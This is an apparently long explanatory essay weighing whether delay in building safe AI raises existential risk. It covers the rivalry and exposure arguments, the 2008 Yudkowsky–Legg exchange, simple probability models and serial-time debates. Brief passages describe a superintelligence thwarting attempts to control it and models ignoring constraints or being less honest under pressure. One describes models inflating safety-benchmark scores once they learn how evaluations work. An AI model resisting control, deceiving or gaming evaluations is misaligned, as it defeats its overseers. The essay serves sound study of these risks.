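# Does Delay in Building Safe AI Increase Existential Risk?

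## What is the argument that slow progress on safe AI is dangerous?

People who debate delay in AI safety mostly agree that human extinction is possible, but they disagree about whether taking longer to build a very powerful AI that people can trust makes it more or less likely. One side argues that delay is dangerous because less careful developers will meanwhile build an AI that nobody can trust, and because war, engineered disease and other threats will continue. The other side argues that extra time gives researchers a chance to find flaws that would otherwise prove fatal.

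The argument concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence could thwart any attempt to keep it from achieving its top goal, so a bad goal would create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

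Friendly AI is the older name for safe AI, a superhuman AI whose design makes its goals reliably good for humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that set out to build such a system. By 2015, Yudkowsky's glossary entry *Friendly AI* called it "an old term", and the Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* page dates the switch to "AI alignment" to about the same year. Unsafe AI is an AI of comparable power whose builders had no reliable way to make its goals good or keep it under control. It need not be hostile, as in Bostrom's example of a machine whose only top goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore turns the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

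The argument about delay starts from the premise that an unsafe superintelligence takes less work to build than a safe one. Both require capability research, which makes AI more powerful. A safe one also requires safety research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its builders intended, to understand what happens inside it, and to test it. The Alignment Forum page similarly notes that Friendly AI is a much narrower class than AI, and that most ways of building a powerful system offer no means of giving it precise goals.

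### Rivalry and exposure

The argument comes in two versions, which people often run together.

In the rivalry version of the argument, several groups are trying to build very powerful AI, and some of them care little about safety. Building AI is easier without having to make it safe, so if the careful groups are slow, a careless one is likely to finish first. The first superintelligence may be unstoppable, so a safe design developed afterwards may be too late to help.

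Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gave an early account of why delay might make unsafe AI more likely. He argued that more computing power lowers the brilliance needed to build an AI, because brute force can substitute for insight, but does not obviously lower the brilliance needed to work out a theory of Friendliness. As computers get cheaper each year, more people become able to build a dangerous AI, while a safe one remains as hard to build as before.

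At the time, he expected the Friendliness work to take less than a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the AI, so differences in funding or talent would matter far more than which projects had skipped it. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that crude methods such as directed evolution would work as well as careful design. There, a single project that "cheated" would finish ahead of the others. He guessed that humanity might survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. He based these forecasts on his own theory of how AI would develop and had no measurements to support them.

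The rivalry continues even if one careful team builds a powerful AI and isolates it from the internet. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) pointed out that other teams are probably not far behind. They may be less cautious, so confinement may only postpone the danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks, now makes the same argument. It warns that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives this as its reason for dropping an earlier commitment to hold its own models to an acceptable level of risk whatever its competitors did. The company acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen" and doesn't estimate how likely it is.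 Because Anthropic sells AI, the conclusion is convenient for it, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to want an estimate of that likelihood.

According to the exposure version of the argument, a safe superintelligence could remove or reduce many of the other dangers humanity faces, so each year without one is another year of facing them without its help. This would hold even if the world had only one AI laboratory and that laboratory were careful.

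Bostrom's paper contains the classic statement of the argument, which compares the dangers of superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things, including weapons, atom by atom). He reasons that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both. He concludes that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk.

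Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% chance of ending humanity and superintelligence a 20% chance. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 80%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Building superintelligence first is eight points safer, but only because its risk is 20% in both cases. If safety researchers used the extra years to reduce that risk to 10%, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would rise to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and waiting would be the better choice. The argument therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's condition that superintelligence be built "with great care".

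Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that success with safe AI reduces the danger from nanotechnology more than success with safe nanotechnology reduces the danger from AI, so the order in which they are developed matters. A Friendly AI working on nanotechnology could work on defences and refuse to work on weapons. According to a passage reproduced in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a superintelligence would also speed up nanotechnology as a whole, which would shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them.

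The exposure version differs from the simpler complaint that delay postpones enormous benefits, such as cures for disease. Those losses are real, but they are not existential risks. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many happy lives advanced technology could sustain across the reachable universe, and found that delaying it would mean an extremely large loss. He still concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should prioritize the safety of technological development over its speed, because delay loses only part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. On this reasoning, delay matters mainly when it changes the chance of reaching that future.

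### The exchange of 2008

Yudkowsky himself was among those who turned against the rivalry version. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an autobiographical blog essay, Yudkowsky (2008) describes realizing in late 2002 that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they made sense at all, would have been lethal. Until then he had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed. He also reports that when he raised the subject of safety with other would-be builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities), they tended to reply that projects that care nothing for Friendly AI "will beat you to the punch" if you delay. He admits that he used to say such things too.

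Part of his answer is a guess that developers can vividly picture a rival's headline or an empty bank account, but that a mistake of their own that kills six billion people doesn't seem quite real to them. He grants that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. Even if he is right, the guess settles little, because developers who are afraid of losing a race can still be correct about who will win it.

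His other point is stronger. He writes, "I was not being graded on a curve", meaning that being better than the competition is no protection. If a superintelligence's design has a fatal flaw, it kills everyone, even if its builders ran the most careful project in the world and had a good argument for taking the risk.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness completely before building a powerful AGI, and he thought this was risky. He argued that anyone working on safety without a concrete AGI design to look at would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on that order was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems cannot be separated, because doing the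 right thing is "not a module, it is the AI". He added that the problem is pass-fail and does not get easier when there is less time to solve it.

Legg was not persuaded. He wrote that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers he talked to thought AGI safety was nuts. He therefore preferred a first superintelligence that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since it is likely to be the one that matters.

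Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that going faster is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome, since beating a careless rival gains nothing if your own machine also kills everyone. He accepted that a design known to have even a 1% chance of working should go ahead if the alternative were 99.9% certain doom, but he denied that hurried safety work produces such a design. He compared it to guessing a 150-bit key, where someone who has found the first 100 bits and gets ten more at the last minute still can't open the lock.

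Legg and Nesov's central disagreement is about whether partial safety work helps, more than about the value of speed. If each piece of safety work adds some chance of survival, Legg is right, and launching a half-safe AI first is better than letting a reckless one launch first. If safety works like Nesov's key, partial work doesn't help until it is complete, and rushing it only changes who causes the disaster. Neither man had evidence for his assumption, and nobody had yet built anything close to the systems they were discussing.

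Safety research can still matter if another team builds AGI first, as long as that team is able and willing to use it. Replying to Legg two years later, a commenter called Kingreaper noted that if Yudkowsky finished a theory of Friendliness just as someone else finished an AGI, the two might be combined.

The commenter Yvain argued that if a team that has thought about safety would already build a less dangerous AI than its rivals would, it should keep researching until the last moment at which it is still confident of winning, and that the hard part is knowing when that is. Yudkowsky replied, admitting that he was generalising from his own case, that people reckless enough to charge ahead are mostly not capable enough to succeed, and that the capable ones soon see the danger and slow down. A later commenter, William_Quixote, objected that intelligent people can have different values, or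 can work inside institutions that push them to take risks with other people's lives, and gave oil executives as an example. His view seems stronger, because the rivals that worry Anthropic are frontier developers, some of the most capable organisations in the field.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the thread, gave perhaps the fairest verdict. He wrote that the argument for cutting precautions because a rival is worse "is not wrong", since arms races are nasty, but that it goes wrong when people use it in a biased way.

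### Three kinds of delay

Much of the 2008 quarrel was about one team waiting while others carried on. "Delay" also covers other situations, and the argument is much stronger in some than in others.

A safety lag occurs when safety research arrives later but the date of unsafe AI stays the same, as if a town's swimming pool were due to open in June and its lifeguards' course slipped from May to July. In this case the argument is almost undeniable, because a later safeguard is more likely to arrive after the danger does, and nobody in the 2008 thread disputed that. But the remedy is faster safety research, and a safety lag gives no reason to build powerful AI sooner.

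One-sided delay means that a careful developer waits while others continue. This may increase the risk if it lets a less careful developer build the technology first. Anthropic describes this case, and the rivalry version of the argument was made for it. The argument is weaker if the careful developer is so far ahead that it can wait for a while without being overtaken. It is also weaker if the developer's own AI would be about as dangerous as its rivals', because losing to them would then make little difference to safety.

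Shared delay means that all the relevant developers slow down or stop together. The rivalry version of the argument does not apply as long as everyone complies, but in 2001 Yudkowsky did not believe they would. He argued that a ban would give the lead to rogue states and fringe groups, and that a failed attempt at shared delay would become one-sided delay. He also warned that people who fear all existential risks equally may choose badly among them. In his hypothetical example, some people may prefer a 95% chance of running a 90% risk, with a 5% chance of avoiding it altogether, to the certainty of running a 20% risk, even though the first option carries an 85.5% chance of catastrophe. People could make the same mistake when judging any plan that works only if everyone joins.

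Under its policy, Anthropic will not promise to follow on its own the recommendations it makes for the whole industry, but it has committed to staying in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The exposure version of the argument applies even if every AI laboratory observes a halt. Nanotechnology, war and engineered disease would be as dangerous as before, and humanity would face them for longer without help from safe AI. Whether the halt was worth it would depend on how fast those dangers build up compared with how fast safety researchers could make AI less likely to kill everyone.

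## What has to be true for the argument to work?

Both versions of the argument are about whether safe AI arrives before unsafe AI or before some other disaster. A model with two clocks, invented for illustration, shows how much a delay changes that order. Its numbers are not forecasts.

Suppose safe AI arrives at a rate of s a year and unsafe AI at a rate of u a year, and whichever comes first decides what happens to humanity. A rate of 1/20 a year means a chance of about 5% in any year and an average wait of 20 years. In any week, the chances of safe and unsafe AI arriving are in the proportion s to u, so if one arrives, the chance that it is the unsafe one is u/(u + s). Since this holds for every week, it is also the overall chance that unsafe AI comes first.

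| What slows down | Rate of safe AI (s) | Rate of unsafe AI (u) | Chance that unsafe AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/20 | 1/30 | 40% |
| Safe AI only | 1/40 | 1/30 | 57% |
| Unsafe AI only | 1/20 | 1/60 | 25% |
| Both | 1/40 | 1/60 | 40% |

Slowing only safe AI (a safety lag) raises the risk by 17 percentage points. One-sided delay has the same effect if the developer who waits is the one who would have built the safe AI. Shared delay doesn't change whether safe or unsafe AI is likely to come first, but it doubles the average wait for the first of them from 12 years to 24. The odds stay the same even if the rates aren't constant, because doubling every arrival date doesn't change which comes first.

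Shared delay does increase existential risk once the model includes other dangers. Suppose that, each year before any AI arrives, war, engineered disease and other such dangers have a 1/1000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That is close to the 8% a century that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gets by combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for dangerous technologies other than AI. The chance that safe AI comes first is now s/(s + u + 1/1000), or 59.3%. Halving both s and u lowers it by 0.7 points to 58.6%, whereas halving s alone lowers it to 42.1%. Even if the background risk were ten times as high, halving both would lower the chance by only about five points.

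In this model, the speed of safe AI relative to unsafe AI matters far more than the speed of both together. That supports the rivalry version of the argument and makes the exposure version weak. But the model assumes a lot: that unsafe AI needs no safety theory, that when rivals finish does not depend on what careful developers do, that the first system built determines the outcome, that unsafe AI would very likely be catastrophic, and that hurrying safety research does not lower its quality.

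### Unsafe AI needs no safety theory

The argument first assumes that safe AI takes more work than unsafe AI, because it also requires solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* supports this with the example of nuclear fusion. People built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still haven't built a fusion power station. The example is somewhat selective, because physicists had a controlled nuclear fission reactor running in 1942, more than two years before the first fission bomb.

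Taken literally, the assumption also causes trouble for the model. If safe AI requires everything that unsafe AI requires and more, it cannot come first by chance. When all developers have much the same capability research, safe AI can come first only if the safety theory is ready by the time somebody can build an AI. The outcome then depends on when the theory is ready and whether the builder can still use it.

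Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that a builder could make a powerful AI safe after building it. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that developers would have to work with safety in mind from the start. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI, and thought it too optimistic to count on one. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser offered autopilot software as an imperfect analogy.

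Developers now do something similar to what he thought too optimistic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company first trained the model on a broad mix of data, then trained it further to behave according to a written set of values. Nobody knows whether the effects of such late training would hold in a superintelligence. If they do, a late safety method could still be added to a careless developer's AI, as Kingreaper suggested.

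Careless developers may also need some safety research, because an AI that ignores its users' intentions is a poor product. In that case, slowing safety research would also slow unsafe AI. If halving s reduced u by a quarter, the chance that unsafe AI comes first would rise from 40% to 50%, instead of to 57%. If halving s also halved u, the chance would stay at 40%.

### Rivals keep to their own dates

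In the model, u is a fixed number that careful developers can try to beat but not change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disagree in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponents race. Certainty that an opponent will race might justify racing too, but they find such certainty implausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the point to China, arguing that it is not yet determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should not provoke it into racing.

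Suppose a careful developer doubles its speed, so that s goes from 1/20 to 1/10. If rivals keep their current speed, the chance that unsafe AI comes first falls from 40% to 25%. If they also double their speed, the chance returns to 40% and everybody has half as much time. If they triple their speed, the chance rises to 50%, so the careful developer has increased the risk by hurrying.

Rivals can speed up without deciding to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that well-resourced states can probably steal a leading company's model, and that competitors can train their own systems on its outputs. Part of the careful developer's capability research then contributes to u.

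One developer's restraint might also make it easier for others to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved to slow AI. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement while other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The two companies may have been responding to the same events, so this is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Either way, it is hard to treat their dates as independent.

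### The first system settles the matter

The model stops when the first system arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives the usual reason, which is that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate further risks, including a later unsafe AI. This assumption fits a world where one system quickly pulls far ahead of all others.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said in a conversation with the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), that the Singularity Institute's work was relevant only if there was a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise from modest to overwhelming ability. He expected people working with computers to surpass unaided humans in any given field before computers did so alone. A person with a computer might therefore get hold of an extremely powerful technology before any independent superintelligence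 existed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else. An AI at some very high level might provide this advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals one step behind. Gaining the advantage might take a system at level 30 when rivals' systems are at level 15. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further and denies that there will be a discrete "AGI moment", because AI systems are uneven, with school-level knowledge in some areas and graduate-level knowledge in others.

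Suppose, then, that a safe AI that comes first prevents later unsafe ones only half the time, and that otherwise somebody eventually builds an unsafe one. The chance that the world ever gets an unsafe AI is now 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%. Halving s raises it to 79%. The overall danger is much greater than before, but the slowdown adds only nine points instead of 17, because building a safe AI first now does less to prevent an unsafe one.

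A well-behaved first system may also leave other dangers in place. A government might go to war to stop a rival from using its AI, or a small group might use an obedient AI to seize power. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that individually aligned AI systems can still do harm together, through competition and their effects on institutions. The objection would fail if a superintelligence were able and willing to prevent all this, but it would have to be far ahead of everything else, and whether it would be is in dispute.

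### Unsafe AI is very likely catastrophic

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, timtyler objected to what he called a "binary" model, in which humanity either wins or loses. He expected a range of outcomes, some better for existing humans than others. He thought even the chance that our descendants would keep humans around out of historical interest was a matter of degree. An anonymous commenter replied that there are a thousand ways to lose, but that any future containing "six billion corpses" is a loss.

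In counting existential risk, one way of killing everybody is as bad as another, so the reply is fair on that point. But it doesn't address how likely an unsafe AI is to kill everybody, and the argument about delay requires that to be very likely. In reply to Yudkowsky, timtyler also said that treating the problem as pass-or-fail could cause serious trouble if it isn't.

The two-clock model can include this. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if unsafe AI comes first, and b the chance if "safe" AI does. The total risk from AI is then

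risk = b + (a − b) × u/(u + s).

The original model sets a at 100% and b at zero. What a developer gains by coming first depends on the gap between them.

| Catastrophe if unsafe AI comes first (a) | Catastrophe if safe AI comes first (b) | Total risk at first | Total risk if s halves | Cost of being slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| 50% | 10% | 26% | 33% | 7 points |
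| 15% | 0% | 6% | 9% | 3 points |

The bottom row uses a figure from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory model of two countries. The paper assumes that a winner that raced would avoid catastrophe with a probability of 0.85, and that a winner that had observed a moratorium would certainly avoid it. The row shows how much weaker the case for speed becomes when even a reckless winner would probably avoid catastrophe.

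Estimates of a vary widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests perhaps 90% or more for a superintelligence built without any alignment work, and gives a guess of 50% for one built in 2022. It also cites two expert surveys that gave 18% and 5%. The survey figures cover advanced AI in general, including AI built with care, so they are probably too low for unsafe AI.

The high figures rest partly on the idea that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good for people, so an AI with a random goal would almost certainly be harmful. But today's language models do not get their goals at random. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Garriga-Alonso says that training on human writing produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". An AI can understand human values without sharing them, so this understanding does not make it safe.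 Still, it is a reason to doubt that a careless developer's AI would be about as bad as one with random goals.

An AI that is only roughly safe might even help us build a safer one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The genie knows but doesn't care* raised the possibility that people could use an AI that approximately cares about its user's intentions, and does not improve itself very quickly, to work on controlling AI better and perhaps eventually to build a Friendly one. If that is right, Legg's machine that would "only probably kill us" has another advantage, since it could lead to something safer if it doesn't kill us.

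Some of the disagreement is about values rather than probabilities. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the usual case for delay depends on ethical assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian. One could make a utilitarian case by arguing, for example, that the AIs would have no morally valuable consciousness. Someone who thinks the AIs would have it may not consider a future full of them a total loss, even without humans. That person should place less value on avoiding unsafe AI, even though the chance of human extinction is the same.

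### Hurrying does not spoil safety research

Doubling s raises the chance that safe AI comes first from 60% to 75%, as long as the hurried design is as safe as the slower one. Suppose one in five hurried designs has a fatal flaw that slower work would have caught, so that the careful developer sometimes builds unsafe AI itself. The chance of getting safe AI first is then 75% × 0.8 = 60%, the same as without hurrying. If more than one in five is flawed, hurrying lowers the chance.

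Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that hurry spoils the work, though he had no data on this. He wrote that researchers have to stop thinking about their rivals and the time pressure before they can see what the problem requires. In theory they could attend to the race and the problem at once, but he thought that in practice they won't.

The argument depends heavily on how a developer hurries. More researchers can work on separate parts of a problem at the same time, although *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that each may get less done. Cutting the time for tests or speeding up the whole programme, including capability research, may be riskier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if racing makes AI advance twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for safety research for only half as long before a more powerful one replaces it. They conclude that less safety work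 gets done by the time developers reach any given level of capability.

A developer in a hurry may not notice the loss of quality. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of testing can inflate measured safety. A rushed team that relied on such scores could believe that it had gained speed without losing quality.

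### When the same companies build both

The two-clock model is easiest to picture with two separate groups, one careful and one careless, which is roughly what people had in mind in 2008. Today the same companies do both capability and safety research, and they sometimes produce the safer and the less safe AI on the same day.

Nobody can give separate arrival dates for safe and unsafe AI when they are versions of one system. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anthropic gave Fable extra safeguards against dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxed some of them in Mythos for vetted users. AI companies may use even fewer safeguards internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that internal safeguards are often missing.

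Safety also doesn't arrive all at once. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from its models' misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September it had changed this to "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than the earlier Mythos 5. It ignored explicit constraints less often than its predecessors but was less honest under pressure. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and none of these models is a superintelligence, so the ratings are a poor guide to how dangerous a superintelligence would be. But they do show how hard it would be to say when safe AI had arrived.

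Großmann thinks there will never be a day when AI safety is finished. He cites results in computer science showing that no general procedure can certify that every sufficiently complex system will meet a safety requirement in all conditions. He grants that these are worst-case results, which leave room for guarantees about narrower systems. He is arguing against MIRI's demand that AI development stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem, but people who want to hurry towards safe AI also assume that safety can be finished. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* rejects this assumption too, and predicts that safety will come from many imperfect layers of defence, with work continuing after release.

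Making an AI safer in one respect can make it more dangerous in another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that, other things being equal, aligning an AI better with some group lowers the risk that the AI takes over but raises the risk that the group misuses it. For example, an AI that does exactly what a tyrant wants is well aligned with the tyrant but isn't safe.

A model with one frontier and a gradually changing danger suits this situation better. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory at full speed spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety research. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the hazard (the risk of catastrophe per unit of time) at every later level of capability. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to an 11% chance of catastrophe.

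*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts numbers on a related model, in which AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to 40%, which reduces the total hazard from 1.39 to 0.51. Both percentages are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper sets the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%. The result shows what someone who accepts those judgments must believe about safety research. It can't show that the judgments are right, so it isn't strong evidence for delay.

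The pause helps so much because it stops only capability research, while safety research continues. In the two-clock model, this resembles slowing only unsafe AI, which lowered the chance that it would come first from 40% to 25%. If both kinds of research slowed equally, developers would reach each level of capability with the same safety knowledge as before, and would spend longer exposed to the models already in use.

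Extra time can lower the total risk even if it doesn't change which kind of AI is likely to arrive first. Suppose unsafe AI has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, "safe" AI has a 10% chance, and the background risk from other disasters is 1/1000 a year. The total risk is then 26.9%. Halving both s and u raises it to 27.7%, because there is more time for other disasters to happen. But if researchers keep testing and repairing designs at full speed during the extra years, and this cuts the risk from "safe" AI from 10% to 5%, the total falls to 24.8%. The original model cannot produce this result because, in it, safe AI carries no risk to begin with.

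## Is safety research slower than capability research?

In the two-clock model, the odds stay the same when safe and unsafe AI slow down equally, but one may slow down more than the other. If weaker economic growth halved the rate of unsafe AI and cut the rate of safe AI by only a quarter, the chance that unsafe AI comes first would fall from 40% to 31%. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that growth does speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI, because money can't easily buy much of what safety research needs.

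Serial time is the calendar time taken by a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times. Adding people speeds up only the work they can do in parallel.

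Suppose a project contains a chain of S years that nobody can shorten, plus P person-years of work that any number of people can share. With n researchers it takes

time = S + P/n years.

In an invented example, safe AI needs ten years of sequential work plus ten person-years of work that researchers can divide among themselves. Unsafe AI needs two years of sequential work plus 38 person-years of divisible work. With two researchers on each project, safe AI takes 15 years and unsafe AI takes 21. With ten on each, safe AI takes 11 years and unsafe AI takes just under six. Adding the same number of researchers to both projects therefore makes unsafe AI arrive first, even though it takes twice as much work in total.

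### The 2013 argument about economic growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought that if humanity failed to get Friendly AI, the most likely reason would be the long sequence of steps required. Researchers needed a theory of how an AI could repeatedly improve itself without its goals changing, and they might also fail to give it the right goals in the first place. He expected this work to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight than work on unsafe AI, whose builders could "cobble together lots of pieces". He also expected unsafe AI to gain more from computing power, as he had argued in 2001.

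If he was right, faster economic growth speeds up unsafe AI more than safe AI. Growth pays for more safety research, as he acknowledged, but it also pays for more AI research of every other kind. He wrote that he would prefer a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035. He wanted to know whether well-meaning people should take or avoid the chances they happened to get to speed up the world economy. He didn't propose trying to slow it, which he thought would achieve very little and could be risky.

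Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument needed five separate claims to be true. He didn't see how anyone could give any of them more than an even chance, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%. Five even chances multiply to about 3%, so he presumably rated some of them lower. Yudkowsky answered with his own rough odds, merging two of the claims and dismissing another as irrelevant.

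| Claim | Yudkowsky's odds in favour |
|---|---|
| Whether people build safe or unsafe AI largely decides how good the future is | 5:1 to 10:1 |
| This will happen quite soon | Irrelevant, in his view |
| Safe AI depends on hard insights, which divide among many workers less well than the work on unsafe AI | 2:1 to 4:1 |
| Growth today noticeably affects AI research | 10:1 or better |

Multiplying these odds, with 10:1 for the last row, gives the argument a 51% to 66% chance. The two men's estimates for the same list differed by a factor of at least fifty.

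Yudkowsky accused Christiano of an "unpacking fallacy", which is making an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. He said he could have done the same to the moon landing. Christiano denied that this was a fallacy. He said Yudkowsky had described one specific route by which growth does harm, while growth could do good in many ways that did not depend on a detailed story about the future. A commenter who looked up the psychology found experiments in which people's estimates changed with how finely the question was divided, but none that tested the mistake Yudkowsky had in mind.

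Christiano's stronger point was that the effect would be small. He guessed that even if the whole story were true, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. With a 1% chance that the story is true, the expected harm is 0.00002%, and he thought the benefit from a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger. Yudkowsky replied that he was estimating only whether the effect was good or bad, and he admitted that other effects of growth might reverse the answer. That is a serious weakness, because almost any other effect can outweigh a tiny one. Christiano also asked whether the main effect of economic progress in 1600 was on how people divided up AI research. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because growth pays directly for AI systems.

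Another commenter, Wei Dai, gave a different reason for his assumption that slower growth was good. Suppose that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that each year the world does ten units of work on unsafe AI and one on safe AI. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then in either case, because they always do a tenth as much work as the others. But in this example growth removes about 65 years in which something, such as a political decision or a wave of recruits, could have changed that ratio.

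Dai also doubted that Yudkowsky had found the right bottleneck. He wrote that humanity has a lot of technical talent that safety researchers could eventually recruit, but much less untapped philosophical talent, so giving an AI the right goals might be harder than keeping its goals stable. After reading the debate, he said he should perhaps be less certain about growth.

Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that economic growth has the opposite effect on serial work. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, in sequence, work that several people would have shared, and no newcomer has to start from ignorance. She compared growth to slowing down time, since robotic cars and better coffee lids leave researchers more time for their work.

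Her argument works if growth speeds up thinking as much as practical tasks. She recognised that it might not, but didn't think this was obvious. A faster computer shortens a sequence of experiments, but it is harder to see how it shortens the years a person may need to find the right concept, which is what Yudkowsky was worried about.

### Soares's 25-year chain

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, applied the idea to individual researchers who justified work that made AI more powerful by saying that it helped alignment even more. He argued that such work usually does more harm than good, because it uses up serial time in exchange for progress that more people could have made anyway.

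In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains that four people could work on in parallel, but each chain takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves them a year short, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work.

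Soares thought that many people could share the work of observing how AI systems behave, but not the work of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He compared the second kind to general relativity, which he thought someone had to go away and work on for years. He noted that a scientific field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, sees what is wrong. If alignment needs three such rounds, a rush of researchers in the final five years of AI development won't be enough, even if, as some people claim, safety research is most productive on nearly finished systems. He also observed that talented newcomers tend to start new lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones, so having four times as many researchers doesn't cut the time needed to a quarter.

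Soares's readers knew the 25-year figure was made up, and some also questioned the structure of the model. One asked whether building unsafe AI involves a chain of its own. If it does, only the people working on that chain bring AGI closer, and a safety researcher who helps with the divisible part of capability research does little harm. Trammell gives good reasons to think that capability research has such chains. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results before choosing what to try next. Yudkowsky's argument requires only a difference of degree between the two kinds of research, but nobody has measured that difference. Trammell writes that even for capability research, the limits on dividing the work have "barely been studied".

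Another reader said that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineers can divide their work well, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, though many engineers could help once somebody does. The two sides disagree mostly about whether current methods are the beginning of a solution. A third commenter suggested that these methods might be enough without a complete theory, if each aligned AI helps people align a slightly more capable one and the methods stay ahead of the systems. The long sequence of work would then be split into shorter ones, with AI doing some of the work.

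### The record of the theory-first programme

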